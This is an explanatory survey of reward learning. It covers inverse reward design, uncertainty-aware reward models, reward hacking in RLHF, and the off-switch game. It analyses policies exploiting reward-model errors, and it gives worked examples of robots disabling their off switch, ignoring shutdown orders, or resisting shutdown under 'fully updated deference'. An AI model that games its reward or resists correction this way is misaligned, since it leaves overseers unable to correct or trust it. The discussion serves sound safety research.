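Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason for designers to keep writing reward functions, rather than communicate in some other way, even if the robot will not take them literally. Nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by setting its motors directly, and most attempts would produce motion that serves no purpose. Any reward function, even a poor one, picks out behaviour that is best for some goal.

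In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had people design rewards for a robot arm. Designers normally tune one reward function until it works in all the training environments, but a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. In independent reward design, designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the robot combines these as it would any other independent signals.

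Thirty people tried both methods in a grid world. Another 60 used sliders to set the weights for a simulated arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. On average, independent design took 51.4% less time. It also led to 69.8% less regret (the true reward lost compared with the best possible plan) in new environments. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two, the trade-offs were easy under either method, and with all five, every environment was as hard as the whole problem.

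The grid-world study also gives some direct support for inverse reward design. When people had written a single reward for all five environments, treating it as evidence led to lower regret than taking it literally. The robot planned for the average of the posterior, so caution can't explain the gain. Presumably the average of many reward functions that fit the training environments is a better guess than the one a person happened to choose.

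Ratner and colleagues, however, showed participants the desired route and asked for a reward that reproduces it, so participants did not have to decide what they wanted. This tests whether people can turn a goal into numbers, whereas Alice's problem was that she forgot part of the goal.

### Good surprises and familiar-looking lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot which avoids everything new will also avoid a pot of gold. In the example above, gold on an unfamiliar square would have the same three possible weights as lava, and the robot would go around it for the same reason.

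In the opposite failure, the robot doesn't notice that something is new. *Inverse Reward Design* mentions a version of Lavaland in which the only features are the red, green and blue values of each square. Suppose a target is yellow (1, 1, 0), grass is green (0, 1, 0) and lava is red (1, 0, 0). Red is yellow minus green, so under any linear reward, the reward for lava equals the reward for a target minus the reward for grass. Every hypothesis on which Alice prefers targets to grass therefore gives lava a positive reward. The robot is then certain that lava is good, and worst-case planning can't help. It would need at least one hypothesis close to the true reward, and these features don't allow one.

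A related proposal, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains policies against a set of plausible proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward. This approach, too, protects the agent only from mistakes that the set covers.

### Asking about new things

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the better use of the posterior. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed this idea in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. Their robot offers the designer a small set of reward functions, chosen by expected information gain. The designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment, and the robot updates its posterior.

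One example is an assistant that buys plane tickets. Alice wants a cheap flight but would pay 5 dollars more to avoid a stop and 3 dollars more to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward until the assistant picks the best flight on the list, a nonstop one for 7 dollars, without noticing that her reward ignores overnight flights. The assistant can't tell from that pick how she would choose between two worse flights, so it offers her two reward functions, one that leads to a 6-dollar overnight flight and one that leads to an 8-dollar daytime flight. She picks the second, and the assistant learns that she minds flying at night.

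A designer who picks the best of four proxies gives one of four possible answers, but comparing the proxies in pairs can reveal their full ranking, which is one of 24 possibilities. In simulations, small random questions overtook the original method after as few as five answers, and well-chosen ones did even better. The robot can also ask the designer to set a single weight with the others fixed, which may be easier than comparing two very different behaviours.

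None of this helps the agent learn the lava weight. Both options in a question play out in the training environment, which has no lava, so the answer can't depend on that weight. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The robot has to ask about the environments where it is used. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot collects the environments it meets into batches, asks the designer to judge a few reward functions in each one, and plans cautiously in the meantime. In a simulated grid world, it recovered the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, or about 40 when new features appeared with each batch. When the questions covered only a single environment, the robot came close to the best behaviour after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward.

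In these tests, the cautious planner earned much less than the ordinary one while the robot was still unsure of the reward, and it caught up only when the robot had almost identified it. Liampas calls the cautious planner's tendency to ignore its goal and stay somewhere safe "blindness to success". His best-performing rule subtracted the variance of the reward from its average, which can make a robot far too cautious. In the lava example, crossing has an average reward of 0 and a variance of about 67, so it scores −67. A robot with this rule would accept a guaranteed loss of 50 to avoid a square where it could lose at most 10.

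Caution is easier to defend as a temporary measure, from the first encounter with lava until the designer answers. The length of the wait depends on the designer, who has to answer separately for every environment in the batch. In both studies, a program that knew the true reward gave the answers, with some random errors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to ask for less feedback. The method compares a written proxy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and corrects the proxy only where it gave too much reward.

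### How much information a safe reward needs

Losing a robot in lava is minor compared with the catastrophes studied in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which leave the designer much worse off than before deploying any AI. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy reward for outcomes causes such a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. The danger comes from the agent's competence. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal.

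Their lower bound on the information, in bits, is

bits ≥ (1/p) × KL(V, v)

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. V is the lowest acceptable true reward, and v is roughly what the agent achieves by optimising a reward unrelated to the true one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures the difference between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, it is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. An answer to a two-option question supplies at most one bit. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify safe ones for a huge number of contingencies.

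Planning for the worst case does not avoid this problem. If the robot uses its training behaviour as the reference point, the worst-case reward of a route is a fixed function of the route, so it is another proxy to which the theorem can apply.

The proof's weak point is its assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about any other. Reward learning works only because similar outcomes tend to have similar value. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to clusters of outcomes with equal reward, and argue that the factor 1/p could stay just as large. But they still assume that the clusters are independent of one another, so the theorem does not show how much information a real agent would need.

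Marklund and colleagues see two ways to reduce the danger. One is to limit how hard the agent optimises, which can yield better results than having no agent, even with a poor proxy, but also limits what the agent can achieve. The other is to keep updating the reward while the agent is in use, through feedback, questions and observation, as Liampas's robot does on a small scale. The theorem covers only rewards that the designer fixes in advance, and they do not settle when continued learning would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

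## Reward models for language models that report their own uncertainty

The method Christiano and colleagues used on Atari also works for language models, with written responses in place of clips. Developers use the reward model's scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model trains with the score as its reward.

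Optimising against a reward model means searching for responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose a language model writes 16 equally good responses, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring response will be overrated by about 1.8 on average, or by about 3.2 if there are 1,000 responses. As optimisation intensifies, the score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, which is called reward overoptimisation or reward hacking.

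Training makes this problem worse, because the policy can drift towards responses unlike any in the comparisons. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. The prompt was a request for a company that gives back to the community, and the overtrained model answered with a long string of phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The reward model scored this response at 7.1, while a larger reward model, which stood in for the true reward, scored it at −0.9.

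Most experiments on overoptimisation use such a stand-in. A large "gold" reward model labels the comparisons, a smaller proxy learns from those labels, and the gold model scores the final policy. This is cheap and repeatable, but it measures whether a policy scores well on a second reward model, which may have errors of its own.

The standard brake is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximises

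average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. (This β has nothing to do with the earlier one, which measured how reliably a person chooses.) The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales. With β = 1, a response overrated by 3 therefore becomes about 20 times too likely compared with a correctly scored one. With β = 0.5, it becomes about 400 times too likely. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the loss of true reward depends on this same exponential of the error divided by β.

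A strong penalty limits the damage, but it holds back real improvements just as much. It would be better to penalize only where the reward model is likely to be wrong, which requires the model to report how reliable each score is.

### Missing data and noisy labels

A reward model's prediction can be uncertain because the model has seen too few relevant comparisons, which is epistemic uncertainty, or because the labels are inconsistent. If half of the labellers prefer a formal reply and half prefer a chatty one, a model that predicts a 50% chance of either preference is right, and a million more labels won't change the split. A model trained on English small talk may also predict 50% when it compares two answers to a legal question in Japanese, but in that case a few thousand more labels would help. Because both cases can produce the same prediction, the prediction alone isn't enough to tell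 them apart.

Overoptimisation comes mainly from a lack of data, because the policy ends up producing kinds of outputs that nobody has compared. A penalty for label noise would mostly steer the policy away from topics on which people disagree, rather than reduce overoptimisation.

### Estimating the uncertainty

The simplest estimate of uncertainty is the disagreement within an ensemble, as in the Atari work, with members that differ in their random seeds. Because comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores, one member may score two responses 1 and 0 while another scores them 6 and 5. Their scores are far apart even though they agree completely about the preference. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero, so that both members end up near 0.5 and −0.5. According to *RewardUQ*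 (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, this step is crucial and often overlooked.

Full ensembles are expensive, because every member is a language model in its own right. Yang and colleagues got an estimate from a single model instead. They started from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them, written as the product of two thin matrices. They then applied the Laplace approximation to the weights of that correction. It has three steps:

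1. Train as usual and find the best weights.
2. Measure how sharply the training objective curves around them. Sharp curvature means that the data pin a weight down, and flat curvature means that many values would have fitted about as well.
3. Treat the posterior as a bell curve centred on the best weights, with a covariance Σ equal to the inverse of the curvature.

The variance of a response's score is then gᵀΣg, where g lists how much the score changes with each weight. Scores that depend on loosely determined weights therefore have a wide spread. For example, a single weight with curvature 100 has a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the score changes by 5 for each unit of that weight, the score's standard deviation is 0.5. With curvature 4, it would be 2.5.

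Yang and colleagues tried this on a reward model with 70 million parameters. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. When the plain reward model picked from very many responses, the gold score of its picks began to fall. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty helped considerably. These results were for best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the language model itself.

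A third approach trains the reward model to output a distribution. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), Sun, Cheng and colleagues train a model to output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. To predict which of two responses will be preferred, the model averages the usual Bradley-Terry probability over a normal distribution for the difference in reward, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². Both outputs can be trained on ordinary comparisons. Suppose the mean for the preferred response is higher by 2. The model then assigns the actual choice a probability of 88% if the difference has no spread, and about 78% if it has a standard deviation of 2, so training narrows the spread. If the mean for the preferred response is instead lower by 2, the same spread raises the probability of the actual choice from 12% to about 22%, so training widens it.

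That rule rewards a wide spread on training pairs that the model can't get right, so the spread is closer to a measure of label noise than of a lack of data. *RewardUQ* classes models that predict a mean and a variance as capturing noise. Sun and colleagues tested for both noise and a lack of data. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, the reported uncertainty rose until about half were reversed and then fell again, as expected, because a consistently reversed preference is also easy to learn. The uncertainty was also 48–110% higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on familiar chat, although nothing in the training objective requires the model to react to unfamiliar material.

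These reward models report uncertainty as the overlap between a response's score distribution and those of other responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. They use overlap instead of the standard deviation σ because a standard deviation of 10 matters little if other responses score 10,000 points higher or lower. But a response that scores far above all the others overlaps with few of them and therefore counts as fairly certain, even though it may score that high because it exploits an error.

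### From a spread of scores to one reward

Training still requires one number per response. In 2023 Coste and colleagues compared three ways to get that number from an ensemble's scores. One uses the mean. The other two are pessimistic and use either the lowest score or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Real reward models make errors, and pessimism protects an agent against them. Given Ramachandran and Amir's result about average rewards, an agent with an accurate posterior might not need to be pessimistic. The response with the highest mean would, on average, be as good as estimated. In the example with 16 equally good responses, an accurate posterior would have given all of them the same mean.

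Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula. Let p be the reward model's distribution over the reward r of a response. An imaginary adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q, and wants the average reward to be low, but pays for moving away from p. The effective reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

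effective reward = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL(Q, p)]

To solve this, let Z be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution proportional to p × exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. The expression in brackets can be rearranged into

β × KL(Q, Q*) − β log Z

The second term doesn't depend on Q. The first is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals Q*. So the adversary picks Q*, and

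effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average under p. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

The effective reward is the mean minus a fixed multiple, 1/(2β), of the variance. Suppose answer A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and answer B has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With β = 1, A scores 2 − 4/2 = 0 and B scores 1.5 − 0.25/2 = 1.375. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, training on the means would favour A by about 1.6 to 1, but training on the effective rewards favours B by about 4 to 1.

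| β | Answer A | Answer B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | 1.25 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 1.375 | B |
| 3.75 | 1.47 | 1.47 | equal |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.49 | A |
| towards infinity | 2 | 1.5 | A |

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from shifting the probabilities, and the effective reward is the mean. When β is close to zero, there is almost no penalty, and the adversary puts all the probability on the worst case. A normal distribution has no worst case, so its effective reward falls without limit as β approaches zero, while an ensemble's approaches the score of its lowest member.

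If eight of ten reward models score a response at 3 and the other two score it at −1, the mean is 2.2. The exact formula gives 0.54 for β = 1 and −0.6 for β = 0.25, and approaches −1 as β shrinks further. The normal formula with β = 0.25 gives about −3.5, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but still recommend the normal version for small ensembles, because a few scores reveal little about the finer shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

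Using the same β for the adversary and for the policy's penalty leaves one less setting to tune. It also means that pessimism increases automatically when developers weaken the policy's penalty. But the two values serve different purposes, and they don't mathematically have to be equal.

The formula also has an optimistic version, which Hahami and colleagues derive by averaging over the unknown reward, with no adversary. It is β log E[exp(r/β)], or μ + σ²/(2β) when the reward is normally distributed. Answer A would then score 4 and answer B 1.625. The same distribution can justify a penalty, a bonus or neither, so the pessimism comes entirely from the decision to guard against an adversary. A penalty based on σ is useful only if σ is large where the reward model is wrong.

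### How good the estimates are

*RewardUQ* tests this on ordinary comparisons. It covers four methods: an ensemble of small output networks on top of a shared language model, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, dropout (switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the score changes), and a Bayesian treatment of the final layer. The researchers tuned each method on one set of about 62,000 comparisons, repeated the training on two others of about 77,000 and 273,000, and tested all the resulting models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The underlying language models had 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Some were general-purpose models, and others had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons.

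Every method gives each response a range of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges of the two responses don't overlap. The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and subtracts for confident wrong ones:

score = CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W)

W is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, CT is the share it ranks confidently and correctly, and CF is the share it ranks confidently but wrongly. For example, suppose two models both rank 80% of pairs correctly. The first is confident and correct on 60% of pairs and confident and wrong on 5%, so it scores 0.58. The second is confident more often, with 70% and 12%, and scores 0.50. Mistakes are rarer than correct answers, so each confident mistake lowers the score more than a confident correct answer raises it.

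The Bayesian final layer performed best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better on the dataset used for tuning. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the language model frozen did much better when built on an existing reward model, and fell behind the other two on a general-purpose model. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models, which may explain some of their disappointing results. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

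They deliberately did not train a policy, so that the quirks of reinforcement learning would not affect the comparison of the estimates' quality. This makes the comparison clean, but training a policy involves searching for responses on which the reward model errs, and benchmark pairs are not selected this way. A method could rank first on the benchmark and still fail when a policy is trained against it.

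### Pessimism in training

Sun and colleagues did train policies. They split their comparisons in half, training the reward model on one half and a second reward model, which stood in for the truth, on the other. With a plain reward model, the policy's score from the second model began to fall after about 1,500 steps. An ensemble of five delayed the decline slightly. Their own model, with a penalty for uncertainty, delayed it to around 3,000 steps and reached a higher peak. In one example, the policy trained on the plain reward model lectured a user who had asked how much alcohol is safe per day, while the one trained with the penalty answered the question. At ten times the penalty weight they settled on, the policy failed to learn anything stable. Since the two reward models had the same design and similar data, they probably share some errors, which the test can't detect.

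*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, with less favourable results for ensembles. It trained policies on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions (AlpacaFarm). The table gives the percentage of cases in which the gold model preferred the policy's response to a human-written one.

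| Task and policy size | Before training | Plain reward | Ensemble with variance penalty | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
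| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The ensemble with a variance penalty did worse than the plain reward in all four summary settings. It did better than the plain reward on instructions, but there training with the plain reward left the policy worse than it started, and training with the ensemble left it about where it started. The three ensemble members were each smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size equal, which put the ensemble at a disadvantage. However, the ensemble still did poorly with larger members in the one setting where Ono and colleagues tried them.

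The other two methods get their uncertainty from a single reward model. AdvPO, an earlier method, uses the training comparisons to estimate how far off the reward could plausibly be, and trains against a pessimistic reward within that range. It beat the plain reward in five of the six settings, though in one of them by only 0.1 points.

SignCert-PO, which Ono and colleagues propose, is pessimistic about something narrower. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An error in the reward does the most harm when it puts a response on the wrong side of the average. The method therefore asks how far the weights in the reward model's final layer would have to move before the response changed sides:

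distance = |score − group average| / |features − average features|

The features are the numbers that the final layer receives as input. If a response scores 0.5 above its group's average and its features lie a distance of 5 from the group's average features, a shift of 0.1 in the layer's weights is enough to bring its score down to the average. Responses that a small shift could move across the average count for less in training, and those needing the smallest shifts count in the opposite direction. Responses that need a large shift count almost in full. An ordinary penalty lowers a response's score by the same amount regardless of how certain it is that the response is above or below average.

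SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings, and its advantage was largest where the reward model was small or had little data. It still needed the KL penalty, since the gold score collapsed at β = 0.001, as it did under plain training. Several entries in the table come from a single run, and repeated runs of the same method often differed by several points. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings using the gold model, which developers can't do when they don't have access to the true reward. Pessimism can reduce reward hacking in training, but there is weak support for the common method of using an ensemble with a variance penalty, and the better results come from small policies and artificial judges.

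### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues had already found that ensembles work less well when their members share pretraining. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when one of them selected a response as best, the others scored it lower, especially those with a different pretraining seed. Ensembles could use this disagreement to choose better responses. In best-of-n sampling on summaries at the largest size, responses chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons against the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with different pretraining. Averaging the members' scores usually worked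 about as well as more pessimistic ways of combining them.

A policy trained to be a helpful assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the comparisons were lists. Summaries doubled in length, except when the goal was factual accuracy. In that case they became shorter and dropped their numbers, since a vague sentence is hard to get wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these changes high scores, so the scores did not reveal the problem.

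Ensembles tend to disagree about close calls and to agree too much far from the data. Suppose each member has learned from the comparisons that longer summaries are slightly better, and adds about 1 point per extra sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between members. For x extra sentences, the mean is x and the variance is 0.01x². With β = 1, the effective reward is x − 0.005x², which keeps rising until the summary is 100 sentences longer. The members' disagreement grows with length, but far too slowly to keep the reward from favouring much longer summaries. The Lavaland robot that saw only colours was wrongly certain about lava for much the same reason.

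Later theory explains how much an ensemble can achieve. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n reward models removes their independent errors at a rate of 1/√n, but the policy then converges to the one that the shared error would produce. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the point in terms of correlation. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

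σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, four judges reduce the variance to 0.625σ², and infinitely many would reduce it only to 0.5σ². When a program picks the best of K responses, the bound on how much the winner is overrated grows with the square root of this variance times log K. Four judges therefore lower the bound by 21%, and adding more can bring the total reduction to at most 29%. In a test with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

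They also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores can reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges all give a response 3 points, it may deserve 3, or it may deserve 0 and all five scores may be 3 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so any rule for combining them gives the same result. In a test on school mathematics problems, five judges together picked slightly better answers than single judges did. But choosing answers by the minimum score or with a penalty for disagreement gave a correct answer on 13 of 120 problems, compared with 12 when choosing by the mean. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, so the test could only have detected a large difference.

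Using more varied judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the average verdict of four judges: itself and three models from other families. Its accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the average verdict kept improving.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggested measuring how far a response is from the training data, instead of relying on disagreement among the members. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a version of this idea to best-of-n sampling, with a penalty designed to be small for typical responses and large for unusual ones. This penalty doesn't depend on disagreement, so it could catch a response that all judges overrate. But it would also penalize a response that is unusual because it is exceptionally good, which is the pot-of-gold problem from Lavaland.

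The other solution is to use evidence from outside the ensemble. For mathematics, a program can check the final answer. For open-ended prompts, Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families as outside references, but their scores had a rank correlation of −0.21, so they couldn't both be good guides to quality. The obvious alternative for these prompts is to collect new human comparisons of the policy's current outputs, as in the Atari experiments. These would reveal the policy's tendency to write lists, unless the people comparing the answers also prefer lists.

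## The off-switch game: when an uncertain agent lets itself be switched off

New comparisons and corrections help only while people can still change what the agent does. The most direct way to do that is to switch the agent off, and an agent with almost any goal has a reason to prevent it. A robot that earns a point for delivering coffee earns nothing if somebody switches it off before it delivers, so it has an incentive to disable the switch even if its designer never gave it a survival instinct. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when uncertainty about the reward removes this incentive.

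### The incentive to wait

The game has one human and one robot, which is considering a single act. The act is worth U to the human, who knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, but it aims to get the human as much reward as possible. It has three options:

- act straight away and bypass the human, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the act and wait, so that the human either permits it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

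Let p(U) be the chance that the human permits an act of value U. Waiting is then worth E[p(U) × U], where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The better of the other two options is worth E[U] or 0, whichever is larger. So

incentive to wait = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human permits the act when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0. Neither acting nor switching off can yield more, so the incentive to wait is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad.

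Suppose the act is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting yields 2.8 − 1.8 = 1.0 on average. Waiting yields 2.8 on average, because the human blocks the act whenever it would do harm. The incentive to wait is therefore 1.8, the average loss that the human prevents. The robot is like the one that could ask about coffee or tea, except that here the human answers by switching it off or letting it act.

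The robot has reason to let itself be switched off only if the human's decision depends on U. If lightning cut the robot's power 30% of the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7, and the robot would do better to protect itself. A robot that treated the human's decision as random in the same way would also try to prevent the human from switching it off.

### Human error

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is worth 2.8(1 − e) − 1.8e = 2.8 − 4.6e, which is more than 1.0 only while e is below about 0.39. That is a lot of error, but the robot tolerates less of it as it becomes more confident that the act is good:

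| Probability that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 3.96 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0% |

If a robot is certain that the act is worth +4, waiting for the human loses it 4e on average, where e is the probability that the human wrongly switches it off. It will therefore bypass the human if there is any chance of such an error. If the human never errs, the robot is indifferent between acting and waiting.

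Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the human as noisily rational instead of assuming a fixed error rate. In the example above, the robot would wait for the human if the human's temperature were below about 10.8. At that temperature, the human blocks the good act 41% of the time and permits the bad one 36% of the time.

If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

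σ² × E[p′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here p′(U) is the slope of p, or how much more likely the human is to permit an act that is slightly better. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled its best guess at random, and the first is what it gains because the human's decisions depend on U. More uncertainty therefore strengthens the incentive, while a human whose choices barely depend on U weakens it.

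Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. Designers also can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what the human wants can't tell which act to propose. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more acts to choose from.

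In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) changed the game so that the robot must learn the human's preferences from data. In each of 1,000 simulations, the robot saw 30 noisy comparisons and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. A robot that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. Robots with an approximate posterior deferred in some of the simulations, with little difference between the three approximations tested.

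Benavoli and colleagues also argue that the usual way of collecting comparisons makes people look more error-prone than they are. Someone who cares about both price and comfort may be unable to say which of two flights is better. If she has to pick one anyway, she may pick differently next week, and the robot will take the reversal for a mistake. A robot without uncertainty would then bypass her, although she was perfectly rational. They propose letting people answer that they can't compare the options.

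### Several rounds and costly answers

The original game lasts one round, and the human's answer costs nothing. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, changed these assumptions one at a time. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an older name for assistance games. Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.)

In one example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible acts: a, worth −1, and b, worth +1. The robot proposes a, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game the robot would comply, since shutting down is worth 0 and a is worth −1. With 99 rounds left, it does better to sit out the round and propose b in the next one, so it ignores the instruction. The human can only approve an act or order a shutdown, so the robot can't tell a rejection of this act from a rejection of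 everything it might do. Freedman and Gleave add a third answer, "wait", for rejecting a single act. If the human still chooses shutdown, the robot has no reason to stay on.

This repair requires the human to judge correctly, which is harder for a plan with many rounds than for a single act. The human could approve one small step at a time, but that takes effort at every step, and a household robot that asks before picking up each mug would be safe but nearly useless. As with the coffee order, when answering takes the human too much effort, it is sometimes best for the robot to act without asking, though it may still shut down when someone explicitly tells it to. Freedman and Gleave think this partial corrigibility might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, but they don't prove that it would.

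### Fully updated deference

A robot that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose a robot considers three reward functions equally likely. If it picks one and optimises it, it gets 10 if it picked the right one and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3.3. If people switch it off, they achieve 6 on their own, whichever reward function is right, so being switched off is better than guessing. The robot could also stay on, study people until it knows which reward function is right, and then optimise that one. If studying them reduces the reward by 1, this plan yields 9. The robot therefore resists being switched off while it is uncertain, because it can foresee that it will learn enough to do better than people would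 on their own.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this in their conclusion. In their game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In the example with +4 and −6, waiting is worth 2.34 if the human errs 10% of the time. A robot that could learn the act's value another way would get 2.8, minus any reward it lost by finding out. It would disable the switch if that loss was less than 0.46.

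A robot that believes it can't learn what people want from their behaviour has no reason to wait for them to decide whether to switch it off. If their behaviour carries no information about the reward, neither does that decision. By Ramachandran and Amir's result about average rewards, uncertainty that the robot can't resolve has no effect on what it does, because it acts as if the average of the possible rewards were the true reward.

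*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot can remain uncertain about the goal even after watching a person choose an action perfectly, because the same action may be just as good for another goal. But this uncertainty supports deference only if pressing the switch would help resolve it and the robot has no easier way to do so.

Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that a fully updated robot may be right to stop deferring. If the true reward is among its hypotheses and it has weighed the evidence correctly, it has learned what people want, and switching it off would leave them worse off by their own standards. If it is wrong, it must have started with a bad prior, misread people's behaviour or become too confident. These problems are serious, but they can affect any method of learning a reward, and updating on more evidence does not cause them.

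The reply is right about where the danger lies, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where the learning has gone wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that its makers believe is optimising human preferences, but that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about its goal and interested in what people tell it about colours. But if all its hypotheses involve paperclips, nothing people do will persuade it to stop making them. Gleave gives the example of a robot that has become convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may conclude that you have a bias against admitting how plain your tastes are.

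How much this matters depends on whether designers can write a prior that includes the true reward and a model of human behaviour that leads the robot to it. If they can, people have little need for the robot to defer once it has learned the reward. But reward uncertainty alone doesn't provide an off switch that still works if the designers get the prior or the model wrong.

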